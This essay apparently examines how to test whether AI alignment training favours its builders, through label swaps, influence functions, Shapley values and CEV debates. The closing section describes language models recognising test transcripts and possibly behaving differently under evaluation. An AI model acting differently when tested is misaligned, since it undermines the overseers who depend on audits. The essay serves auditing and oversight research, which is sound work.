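Exchanging two people's values should not change the model's answers if the two have equal weights or agree. If exchanging values within a control pair of outsiders shifts the answers, then either outsiders also have unequal weights or the exchange itself is disturbing the model.

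Exchanging the values is the hardest step. In the company's example, a staff member supplied 2,000 labels and an outsider supplied 20, on different questions. The exchange replaces the staff member's labels with the outsider's own judgements on the same 2,000 questions, which would take her about 33 hours at a minute each.

The tester could instead predict the outsider's answers, using a personal reward model of the kind Freedman proposes. But on language-model answers, the predictions of Wojtowicz and colleagues were right only 75% of the time. At that accuracy, if the outsider would always choose Y, a quarter of her predicted labels would wrongly favour X, and the measured shift would be a quarter too small.

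*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that models predict an annotator's labels better when that annotator agrees with other people. Predictions may therefore be worst for people who often disagree with others, the people a tester most wants to use. The paper found no significant benefit from having more labels per person. This weakens the suspicion that builders gain simply because a system has more data about them, although the study is correlational.

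Freezing the code matters because technical choices can change a model more than the choice of people does. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, fine-tuned language models on ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Training on every rating reduced the toxicity of the models' answers by 24 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 16 points for training on majority verdicts. That eight-point difference is larger than any they found by changing whose ratings they used.

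After a swap, the tester should keep the code fixed but let it recalculate any numbers it derives from the labels. For example, *RE-PO* (2025) presents a training method that estimates a reliability score for each of 227 annotators and gives less weight to people whose labels keep conflicting with the model's developing preferences. If the method didn't recalculate these scores, a record would keep a score based on somebody else's opinions, and the test would evaluate a training process that nobody uses.

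### How large a shift to expect

No published study appears to have exchanged two annotators' values and retrained a model. The closest experiments change the whole pool of people.

Ali and colleagues took seven language models and trained separate versions of each on ratings from different groups. Each group supplied an equal number of ratings, and all groups rated answers from the same pool. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.4 points. Another language model did the scoring and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

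These shifts are small given that all the raters changed, partly because members of the same group often disagreed with each other. Training on one quality also had no significant effect on the other. A tester should therefore choose held-out questions on subjects on which the builders and outsiders disagree, since other questions could miss the shift.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) compared a model trained on the preferences of all 1,394 people in a public dataset with one trained on the preferences of 145 of them. A lottery chose the 145 to match the US population on seven characteristics, such as age and religion. An automated judge ranked the models' answers against 75 principles that came from about 1,000 US adults. It preferred the model trained on the 145 people 61.8% of the time.

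The full-pool run counted every label equally, while the panel run counted every person equally, so the 61.8% combines the effect of choosing a panel with the effect of giving each member one vote. The panel also supplied only a tenth as many comparisons. To compensate, Sana and colleagues gave each model the same number of training updates. This changed the panel's model more than the full pool's, so they checked that the ranking held with fewer updates. A value swap avoids these complications because it keeps the people, the number of labels and the method the same.

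### How many runs

Two training runs on identical labels give slightly different models, because the random seed affects details such as the order of the labels. Suppose the share of answers that the builders favour varies between seeds with a standard deviation σ of 2 points, and the tester wants to detect a shift δ that is also 2 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of runs per arm is about

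n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ².

An arm is one version of the labels, 1.96 is the value for the 5% risk, and 0.84 is the value for the 80% chance. The result is 15.7, which rounds up to 16 runs per arm. This rises to 17 because the tester has to estimate σ from the same runs. The test has three arms (the original labels, the builder swap and the outsider swap), so it takes about 50 runs.

Matched seeds can reduce this. If two runs with the same seed have correlation ρ, the formula's result is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 would halve it. But even a small change in the labels can make the two runs diverge, so the tester should measure the correlation before relying on it.

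The tester also needs many held-out questions. If a model is equally likely to give either answer to each of 400 questions, chance alone moves its score by about 2.5 points. With 10,000 questions, that falls to 0.5 points.

The required number of runs rises steeply as the shift shrinks. The company's ten staff members supplied half of its 40,000 labels. Suppose that replacing all the labels with those of people who disagree would shift the answers by 5 points, as in the largest of Ali and colleagues' comparisons, and that replacing fewer labels would shift them proportionately less.

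| Staff exchanged with outsiders | Share of labels that changes | Expected shift | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 0.25 points | about 1,000 |
| Five | 25% | 1.25 points | about 40 |
| All ten | 50% | 2.5 points | about 10 |

The tester should therefore swap all ten builders at once with ten outsiders and, as a control, swap two groups of ten outsiders with each other. If the builders had supplied only 0.5% of the labels between them, detecting the effect of even the group swap would take about 100,000 runs per arm, although a shift that small would rarely change an answer.

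### Smaller models and reward models

Retraining a smaller model takes less compute, but it may understate the effect. Sana and colleagues also trained models on data from all the raters, weighting each rater by their chance of selection for the panel. The average Borda score was higher than with the unweighted pool by 0.038 for a model with 1 billion parameters and by 0.076 for one with 8 billion. The training methods ranked in the same order at every size, so a small model can still indicate the direction of a shift.

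Another saving is to retrain only the reward model, but this leaves out the next stage of training, which can magnify a shift. In the ideal case with β = 5, if X's share of the labels falls from 65% to 60%, its share of the answers falls from 96% to 88%. If its share of the labels falls from 52% to 47%, its share of the answers falls from 60% to 35%. The tester can correct for this if the formula holds, but real training only approximates it.

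Some developers have no reward model to retrain. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which both Ali and Sana and their colleagues used, trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

### Leaving one person out

The tester could delete one person's labels, retrain, and see how much the answers change. In the company's example, deleting a staff member's labels lowers X's share from 65% to 63%, and deleting an outsider's labels changes it by at most about 0.03 percentage points.

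But deletion removes questions as well as opinions. If only one annotator had labelled the medical questions, removing her would change the model's medical answers even if her labels counted the same as everyone else's. A swap keeps her questions in the data. Leaving people out one at a time would also take the company 1,010 training runs, not counting repeats.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of a label without any retraining. They answer a question from calculus: if one label counted slightly more in the training loss, how would the trained model change? The effect of label i on a validation loss L, which measures the model's errors on a separate set of comparisons, is approximately

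−∇L · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the label's own term in the training loss, ∇ is the gradient (the direction and rate of change as the parameters vary), and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The tester can add up the effects of all of one person's labels. To simulate a swap, the tester subtracts the effects of the old labels and adds those of the new ones.

This works well when the model has only one parameter, as in the company's example, where the parameter is the gap between the scores of X and Y. The formula divides the change in X's share of the labels by 0.65 × 0.35. If one staff member trades values with an outsider who prefers Y, the formula predicts that the gap will fall by 0.218, and the exact fall is 0.211. If all ten staff members do this, it predicts a fall of 2.18, and the exact fall is 2.31.

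The formula is harder to apply to real reward models because it assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have, and because H is too large to calculate for a language model. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) approximated it for a reward model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained on 15,000 comparisons. They reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, then tested whether influence scores could find them. A randomly chosen reversed label had an 80% chance of getting a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen untouched one. When they reversed labels to favour flattering answers instead, the figure was 71%. Other scoring methods reached about 60%.

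They also tried this on real labels, and human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. A tester can therefore use influence scores to choose which labels to inspect, but a single score is weak evidence against anyone. Min and colleagues add that the worst-case error of their approximation grows with the size of the model. Nobody can measure the actual error, because the exact calculation is infeasible.

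The scores also depend on the validation set, because a label looks suspicious when it makes the model worse at predicting that set. When Min and colleagues used a validation set from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. A builder who chose the validation set could make outsiders' labels look like mistakes.

The same tool could also increase the builders' influence. Min and colleagues simulated an expert and a non-expert who weighed qualities such as correctness and length differently, and used influence scores to adjust the non-expert's priorities. The non-expert's agreement with the expert's labels rose by 15.8%. If a company's own staff are the experts, the method would teach other annotators to label as the staff do.

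### Shapley values

The Shapley value extends the Shapley–Shubik index from votes to data. It credits each person with the average change their labels make to some measure of the model when people add their labels in random order. Calculating it directly requires training a separate model for every combination of people, or 511 models for nine people and about 10³⁰⁴ for the company's 1,010.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, reduce the 511 training runs to nine for DPO and similar methods. They train one model on each source of data and record how much this changes the log-probability of each answer. Adding up the changes for several sources gives the model that would result from training on those sources one after another. This is exact with perfect training, and in tests with four models the errors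 were at most twice the ordinary difference between runs with different seeds.

Their nine sources were datasets, however, and a model trained on one outsider's 20 labels would be very unreliable. A more basic problem is that when a model is trained on each source in turn, each source has its full effect however many labels it has. Suppose one source prefers X to Y 90% of the time, another prefers X 30% of the time, and the pretrained model produces X and Y equally often. With the Bradley–Terry loss, a model trained on the two in turn produces X 79% of the time, whether the second source has a hundred labels or ten thousand. A model trained on the pooled labels produces X 60% of the time if the sources are the same size, and 36% if the second is nine times as large. The shortcut therefore can't detect the extra weight that builders gain by supplying more labels to a pooled run.

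Unequal Shapley values are also weak evidence of unequal treatment. If the measure is how helpful the answers are, people with conventional ideas of helpfulness will get high Shapley values even when everyone has the same weight. To test for anonymity, the tester would have to exchange two people's opinions and check that their Shapley values are exchanged too.

### What a tester needs

| Access | What the tester can do | What stays unknown |
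|---|---|---|
| Questions to the finished model | Compare its opinions with those of builders and of survey respondents | Whether it agrees with the builders because their labels counted for more |
| Labels, with a code for each person and a mark for staff | Count labels per person, recalculate results with one vote per person, and run swaps on a small model | Whether the developer trained on these labels, and how |
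| Labels, code, pretrained model and computing power | Run the full test | What the developer changed after training, such as the system prompt |

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the opinions of reward models on controversial topics with those of demographic groups and found that the models agreed poorly with several groups. A tester could compare a model's opinions with its builders' in the same way. But a model might agree with its builders simply because most annotators do, and the tester couldn't rule that out from the outputs alone.

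The second level of access requires person codes, which a developer may not have kept because pooled training doesn't use them. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), for example, models RLHF without any information about the annotators. Public datasets rarely help, since Sana and colleagues describe theirs as unusual in recording who the annotators were. A swap test does not need data on age or religion.

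At the third level, the developer shouldn't run the test alone, because a dishonest developer could compare each version of the labels with the original, find the one with the builder swap, and adjust the runs. An outsider could run the test on the developer's computers and take away only the scores, which would keep the labels and the model private.

### Outside audits in 2026

Proposals for outside testing have focused on other risks. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants qualified third parties to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. The tests would be mandatory, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic had supported transparency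 bills in California, New York and Illinois, but Amodei wrote that these were no longer enough.

None of the four risks concerns whose values a model learned, so a model could pass every test even if staff had supplied half of its labels. A swap test could be part of the same inspections if the evaluators could also see the labels and run the training code. Until then, a rule could at least require developers to keep the labels, person codes, training code and pretrained model for every model they release, since testers can run a swap test later only if these records still exist.

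## Unequal treatment that a passed test does not detect

A system that serves its builders could pass a permutation test even if the tester has the labels, the code and enough computing power to retrain the model. Anonymity requires only that the output not depend on who holds which values. Builders can still gain from which kinds of values count for more, how many entries there are, and who is on the list. An anonymous rule can also treat some people terribly without any builder gaining from it.

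### Favouring people who think like the builders

Suppose nine residents decide whether to build a flood wall, and the form also asks whether they trust new technology. Two of the nine built the voting system. They and one other resident trust new technology and want the wall. The other six distrust new technology and oppose the wall.

The system computes ρ(Σφ(xᵢ)), where φ turns each form into points for or against the wall, Σ adds up the points, and ρ picks the side with more. Here φ gives three points to a person's choice if they trust new technology and one point if they don't. The wall wins 9 to 6, although six of the nine people oppose it.

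The rule is provably anonymous because the forms carry no names and the same φ processes each one. The table shows what happens when a tester changes the forms.

| What the tester changes | Points for the wall | Points against |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 6 |
| The order of the forms | 9 | 6 |
| One supporter and one opponent exchange both answers | 9 | 6 |
| Everybody's answer on the wall is reversed | 6 | 9 |
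| One supporter and one opponent exchange only their answers on the wall | 7 | 8 |
| Everybody's answer on technology is reversed | 3 | 18 |

Exchanging both answers moves the extra points along with the opinions, so the rule passes the value swap. Reversing everybody's answer on the wall reverses the result, so the rule also treats the two options alike. The favouritism shows in the last two rows, where the result changes although the same number of people want the wall.

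Estimating influence reveals the unequal treatment only if the tester holds fixed the answers that cause it. If the tester draws whole forms at random, all nine residents have the same influence, because each is equally likely to hold the favoured opinion. If the tester keeps the technology answers and tosses a coin for each answer about the wall, residents who trust technology each decide the result 45% of the time, and the others 12%.

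A further test therefore exists, but the tester has to suspect that the technology question matters. On a form with twenty questions, the tester can try each in turn. Free text has no list of questions, so the tester has to guess what to test. For example, the tester can add a sentence praising new technology to some of the statements and check whether the summary moves towards their writers' views about the wall.

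Retraining helps if φ learned its preference from the staff's labels. When the staff exchange values with outsiders and the developer retrains, the extra points should follow the staff's new opinions. If a programmer wrote the extra points in by hand, retraining leaves them in place, so somebody has to read the code to find them.

Builders with good intentions can still favour their own outlook. Yudkowsky considered a version of CEV biased towards positive emotions, which would extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred. He objected that somebody would have to decide which emotions were positive, and he wanted that judgement to come from extrapolating everybody's wish to be better people. His own 2004 rules are open to a similar objection, because they give a wish more weight if a settled philosophy supports it. People who have spent years thinking about what an AI should do probably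 have more settled views than most.

### Duplicates and invented people

Anonymity gives equal weight to entries, which means equal weight for people only if entries and people match one to one. Suppose 60 residents want plan A and 40 want plan B. If a builder adds 21 invented residents who want B, B wins 61 to 60. The system still passes the test because it counts all 121 entries equally, so swapping any two of them doesn't change the result.

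Computer scientists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting again under another name. With two options, a short argument shows how much this property restricts a rule. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that A wins when there are *a* votes for A and *b* votes for B.

1. Nobody should do worse by voting than by staying at home, so one more vote for A can't reduce p.
2. Nobody should gain from a second ballot. So if A already has at least one vote, another vote for A can't increase p.
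3. Together, these mean that p is the same for any number of A votes from one upwards.
4. The same holds for B. Whenever each option has at least one vote, the chance of winning is therefore the same as with one vote each.
5. If the rule treats the options alike, that chance is one half.

A false-name-proof rule, which nobody can manipulate by inventing voters, would toss a coin when 99 people want A and one wants B. Any rule that responds to the number of supporters, including majority rule, is vulnerable to invented voters, so somebody has to check identities. A system that merges identical statements before counting them comes closer to the coin toss, because it counts 99 people who sign the same petition as one.

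The argument depends on a second identity being easy to get. If people must register in person, most won't bother to do it twice. This requirement does little to restrain the builders, who keep the list and can easily add names to it.

Two further tests can check whether a system accepts invented people. A tester can submit 60 invented residents. If the system rejects them all, the tester can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than about 5% of similar ones. The tester can also draw entries at random from the final list and contact the people. If 5% of the entries are invented, 59 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

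Close votes need many more checks. In a 50,100 to 49,900 vote, 201 invented people could reverse the result, and it would take about 1,500 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one of them. In a vote with a 20-point margin, 300 clean checks are plenty, because they indicate that at most about 1% of entries are invented. Someone other than the builders has to draw the sample and find the people without relying on contact details the builders supplied.

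### Who is on the list

Contacting people on the list can confirm that they exist, but it can't show whether anyone is missing. Suppose 110 of a town's 200 residents want a flood wall and 90 don't. The wall would send the water to a village of 30 people downstream, who all oppose it. If the villagers had votes, the wall would lose 120 to 110. Without them it wins, and every swap among the 200 residents passes the permutation test.

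A tester can detect this by treating the choice of the list as part of the system and swapping people on the list with people off it. If eleven residents who want the wall exchange values with eleven villagers, the wall loses 101 to 99, although the 230 people together want the same things as before. This shows that the system doesn't treat the 230 alike. No swap can show that 230 is the right number, because the tester has to choose a population before swapping anyone.

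Arbital proposes that CEV should cover all living humans, and gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. Including them might be a mistake, and if it isn't, people's extrapolated wishes can add them later. Animals might also have very strange extrapolated wishes, such as a world in which they rule over other, suffering animals. The third reason is that people disagree about how much animals matter, so those who care most can use their share of influence to protect them.

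The article admits that the first two reasons would equally justify limiting the list to the people who contributed to the project. But it argues that other humans, unlike animals and the dead, are supporting the project, allowing it to go ahead, or likely to be angry if somebody takes over the world without consulting them.

Taken alone, that argument would also exclude babies and tribes who have never heard of AI. Arbital includes them because they will live in the resulting future, their relatives might take offence, and ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead. These are decent reasons, but they make the boundary depend on moral judgement as well as on who could cause trouble.

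A commenter on the article listed rival proposals for who should get equal weight, including every creature whose wishes a machine could plausibly extrapolate, every human who has ever lived, and the people who would exist in future generations. Each proposal could use an anonymous rule and still produce a different future from the others.

### The case for a chosen few

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* (2011), a LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous Phlebas, argues that CEV should begin with a small group of distinguished people, and suggests Nobel Prize winners, excluding those of the Peace Prize. Such a system would pass any swap test among the laureates while giving nobody else a vote.

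Phlebas argued on practical grounds that scanning seven billion brains may be impossible even after scanners can read one, and that some people would refuse. A few hundred minds would be easier to study in detail, and their wishes would be more likely to cohere because they are more alike. His moral argument started from Yudkowsky's admission that most of humanity might turn out not to be nice when extrapolated. Phlebas had more confidence in people who had dedicated their lives to science. He added that the system might later extend itself to everybody, and that losing a vote at the start matters very little compared with the joy and suffering at stake.

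Commenters criticized the choice of laureates on several grounds. CEV is already based on what people would want if they were smarter, so picking clever people adds little. One commenter saw no reason to think that great scientists have better characters, and another warned against relying on a group of similar people with unusually large egos.

A lottery would answer most of the practical argument. If 1,000 people were drawn at random from the world, a group that makes up 5% of humanity would usually have between 36 and 64 members among them. A group that makes up 0.01% would have only about a 10% chance of having any members. Phlebas was willing to mix distinguished people with randomly chosen ones, but maintained that a good result should take priority over inclusiveness.

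The deeper disagreement was about who may judge. Yudkowsky had argued that a programmer should follow the advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers, which was to consult everybody. Phlebas took this for John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. Phlebas rejected the argument because no such veil exists. Phlebas would rather have al-Qaeda consult all of humanity than a group of fanatics, but saw no inconsistency in thinking that laureates were better than either.

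One commenter replied that this veil differs from Rawls's because the programmer really is ignorant about parts of his own morality, while people in Rawls's thought experiment only pretend not to know who they are. A programmer who picks the wisest people doesn't know whether his idea of wisdom is one of his mistakes, and the al-Qaeda programmer is just as confident in his own idea of wisdom.

Another reply compared choosing one's favourite group to betrayal in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray. If rival projects each pick their own favourites, each has a reason to stop the others. Phlebas found this more convincing and counted it as a reason to include everybody, one that would become important if several projects were close to success at once.

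In 2004, Yudkowsky had already responded to the suggestion that a rare group might have a better vision than the rest. He argued that a machine can only learn what "wiser" means from somebody's judgement of wisdom. It can't work out which definition of wisdom people would choose if they were wiser, because it would already need a definition to do so. It can try to work out which definition they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, and then repeat the process with the improved versions of them. He added that if the best people weren't good enough, the machine would have to extrapolate them further, so it might as well extrapolate everyone.

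This answer is strong against a builder who picks wise people as judges, but it doesn't prove that everybody's judgement is better than a few people's. It shows that the builder chooses the judges either way. An advantage of including everybody is that a rival builder following the same advice would arrive at the same list.

A more cynical reply argued that a builder's only reason to include other people is to win their cooperation, because the builder loses by following humanity's extrapolated wishes if they differ from the builder's own and gains nothing if they agree. Another commenter pointed out that each ally the builder recruits would also prefer a shorter list of people to include, so the final list would be the builder and everybody who could have stopped the project. People without power would have to rely on the kindness of those on the list.

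### A majority that removes a minority

A process that includes everyone may still not protect everyone. Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of people might care about fairness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% could then vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them. The 80% would lose nothing, and the victims couldn't vote because they wouldn't exist yet. The majority could also vote to remove the 20% from the process. He called this a real possibility.

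Such a vote passes every swap test. If Alice is in the majority and Bob is in the minority, swapping their values makes the system remove Alice instead of Bob, as equivariance requires. The remaining 80 people out of every 100 can then vote again. If a bare majority removed the minority each time, 51 of the original 100 would be left after one vote, 26 after two and 14 after three, even though each vote would be anonymous among the people who took part.

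One of Yudkowsky's readers, Christian Rovner, wanted to rule this out from the start. Yudkowsky replied that a machine can learn what an inalienable right is only by asking people, and that a programmer who writes in a list of rights is taking over the world. He expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that extrapolating people's wishes would produce a bill of rights, possibly one that bound all later systems, and he relied on the Last Judge to stop the machine if it didn't.

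He gave a similar reason for not starting with a separate machine for each person, although that would prevent majorities from overruling anybody. People who make decisions together can later choose to separate, but separate machines could never jointly rewrite the rules for how they interact, so the programmers' first mistakes would be permanent. This is a good argument for keeping the rules open to change, but it does little to protect the 20%, since removing them could be permanent too.

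*Wouldn't CEV need to extract consensus values*, a LessWrong post, proposes to consult people behind Rawls's veil. It argues that nobody would vote to deny women full rights if they had a more than 50% chance of being a woman. The veil protects smaller groups less. If removing 20% of people benefits each of the others by 1 unit, a person with an equal chance of being anyone would reject the plan only if each victim lost more than 4 units. For a minority of 1%, the loss would have to be more than 99 units. The veil also doesn't protect the tortured beings in Yudkowsky's example, unless the people behind it might turn out to be one of them.

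A tester can look for this kind of harm by measuring results instead of symmetry. The tester writes profiles in which 80% of people want to exclude or exploit the other 20%, runs the system, and records how well off the worst-off people end up. Anonymity doesn't settle how much harm is too much, so somebody has to decide that.

### One per cent who want to do harm

Arbital's alternative to majority rule lets a minority concentrate its influence on what it cares about most. It adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model for uncertainty between ethical theories, in which delegates for the theories bargain over a decision. In the CEV version, the delegates represent people. Delegates have to bargain as if a lottery among the votes would decide, although no lottery takes place. This gives small groups bargaining power, since a group with 1% of the votes can threaten the others with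 a 1% chance of getting its way.

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) showed how a few people could use that threat. In its example, a tiny number of fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. The fanatics' delegates will vote for this punishment unless the heretics' delegates agree to a lesser one. If the heretics fear a small chance of the worst punishment more than the certainty of the lesser one, their delegates agree, and almost everyone votes for the lesser punishment.

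The worse the worst punishment is, the harsher the lesser punishment that heretics will accept to avoid it. In Arbital's version of the objection, where the fanatics are 1% of people and the worst outcome is 100 times as bad as the best is good, a heretic's expected utility without a deal is −0.01, so the heretic would accept only a tiny punishment to avoid the lottery. If the worst outcome is 1,000,000 times as bad, the expected utility is almost −10,000, and the heretic would accept any certain punishment milder than that. A more capable machine can devise worse punishments, so it makes the deal worse for heretics.

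An actual lottery would usually turn out better for the heretics, because they would have a 99% chance of getting what they want and a 1% risk of disaster. Under the pretended lottery, they are certain to be punished.

The problem can also arise with small groups and modest numbers. A reviewer of the post suggested an example involving cake and spanking with five people, one of whom is a sadist. If the other four each value cake at 1 and a spanking at −10, they expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 from the lottery. They would therefore all agree to a milder spanking worth −1, and nobody would get cake.

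Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital. He called it more than sufficient reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator, and said that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

Dropping the lottery brings back the previous problem. Cederborg warned that any solid majority, however narrow, could then do anything it liked to everyone else. He proposed that the system ignore any preference about a particular person, whom he calls Steve, unless it counts as concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the system considering it. The rule is anonymous because it protects everybody in the same way. It removes the fanatics' threat, and it would also stop 80% of people from disenfranchising the rest by vote.

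The rule would need careful definitions. A fanatic who believes that pain will save Steve's soul could claim to be concerned for his well-being. If Steve is a murderer, other people's wish to lock him up is a preference about him that he may not approve of. Cederborg seems right that most common-sense definitions would block the threat in his example, but a system would also need to handle these cases.

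His broader criticism of any AI that does what a group wants is that Steve has no meaningful say over the preferences that concern him. Anonymity can't help with this, because it guarantees only that his say is equal to everybody else's. If eight billion people voted on what should happen to Steve and each tossed a coin, his own vote would have about a 1 in 112,000 chance of deciding the result.

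To test for spite, the tester runs the system on a profile without any fanatics, then replaces 1% of the entries with fanatics' wishes and measures how much worse off the other 99% become. A small loss is unavoidable in any system that takes everyone's wishes into account, but a large loss means that the rule rewards threats, even though it passes every swap test.

### Systems that recognise a test

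Further tests help little if a system behaves differently when it is being tested. In experiments in 2025, leading language models could distinguish transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use far better than chance, though less reliably than people could. This doesn't show that any model hides favouritism towards its builders, but a swap test would be easy to recognise, because ordinary users rarely submit the same twenty opinions a hundred times with the names moved around. A tester can make recognition harder by using lists from real use, spreading the runs over time and mixing them with ordinary requests. A proof of anonymity avoids the problem because it covers every list, in tests and in ordinary use.
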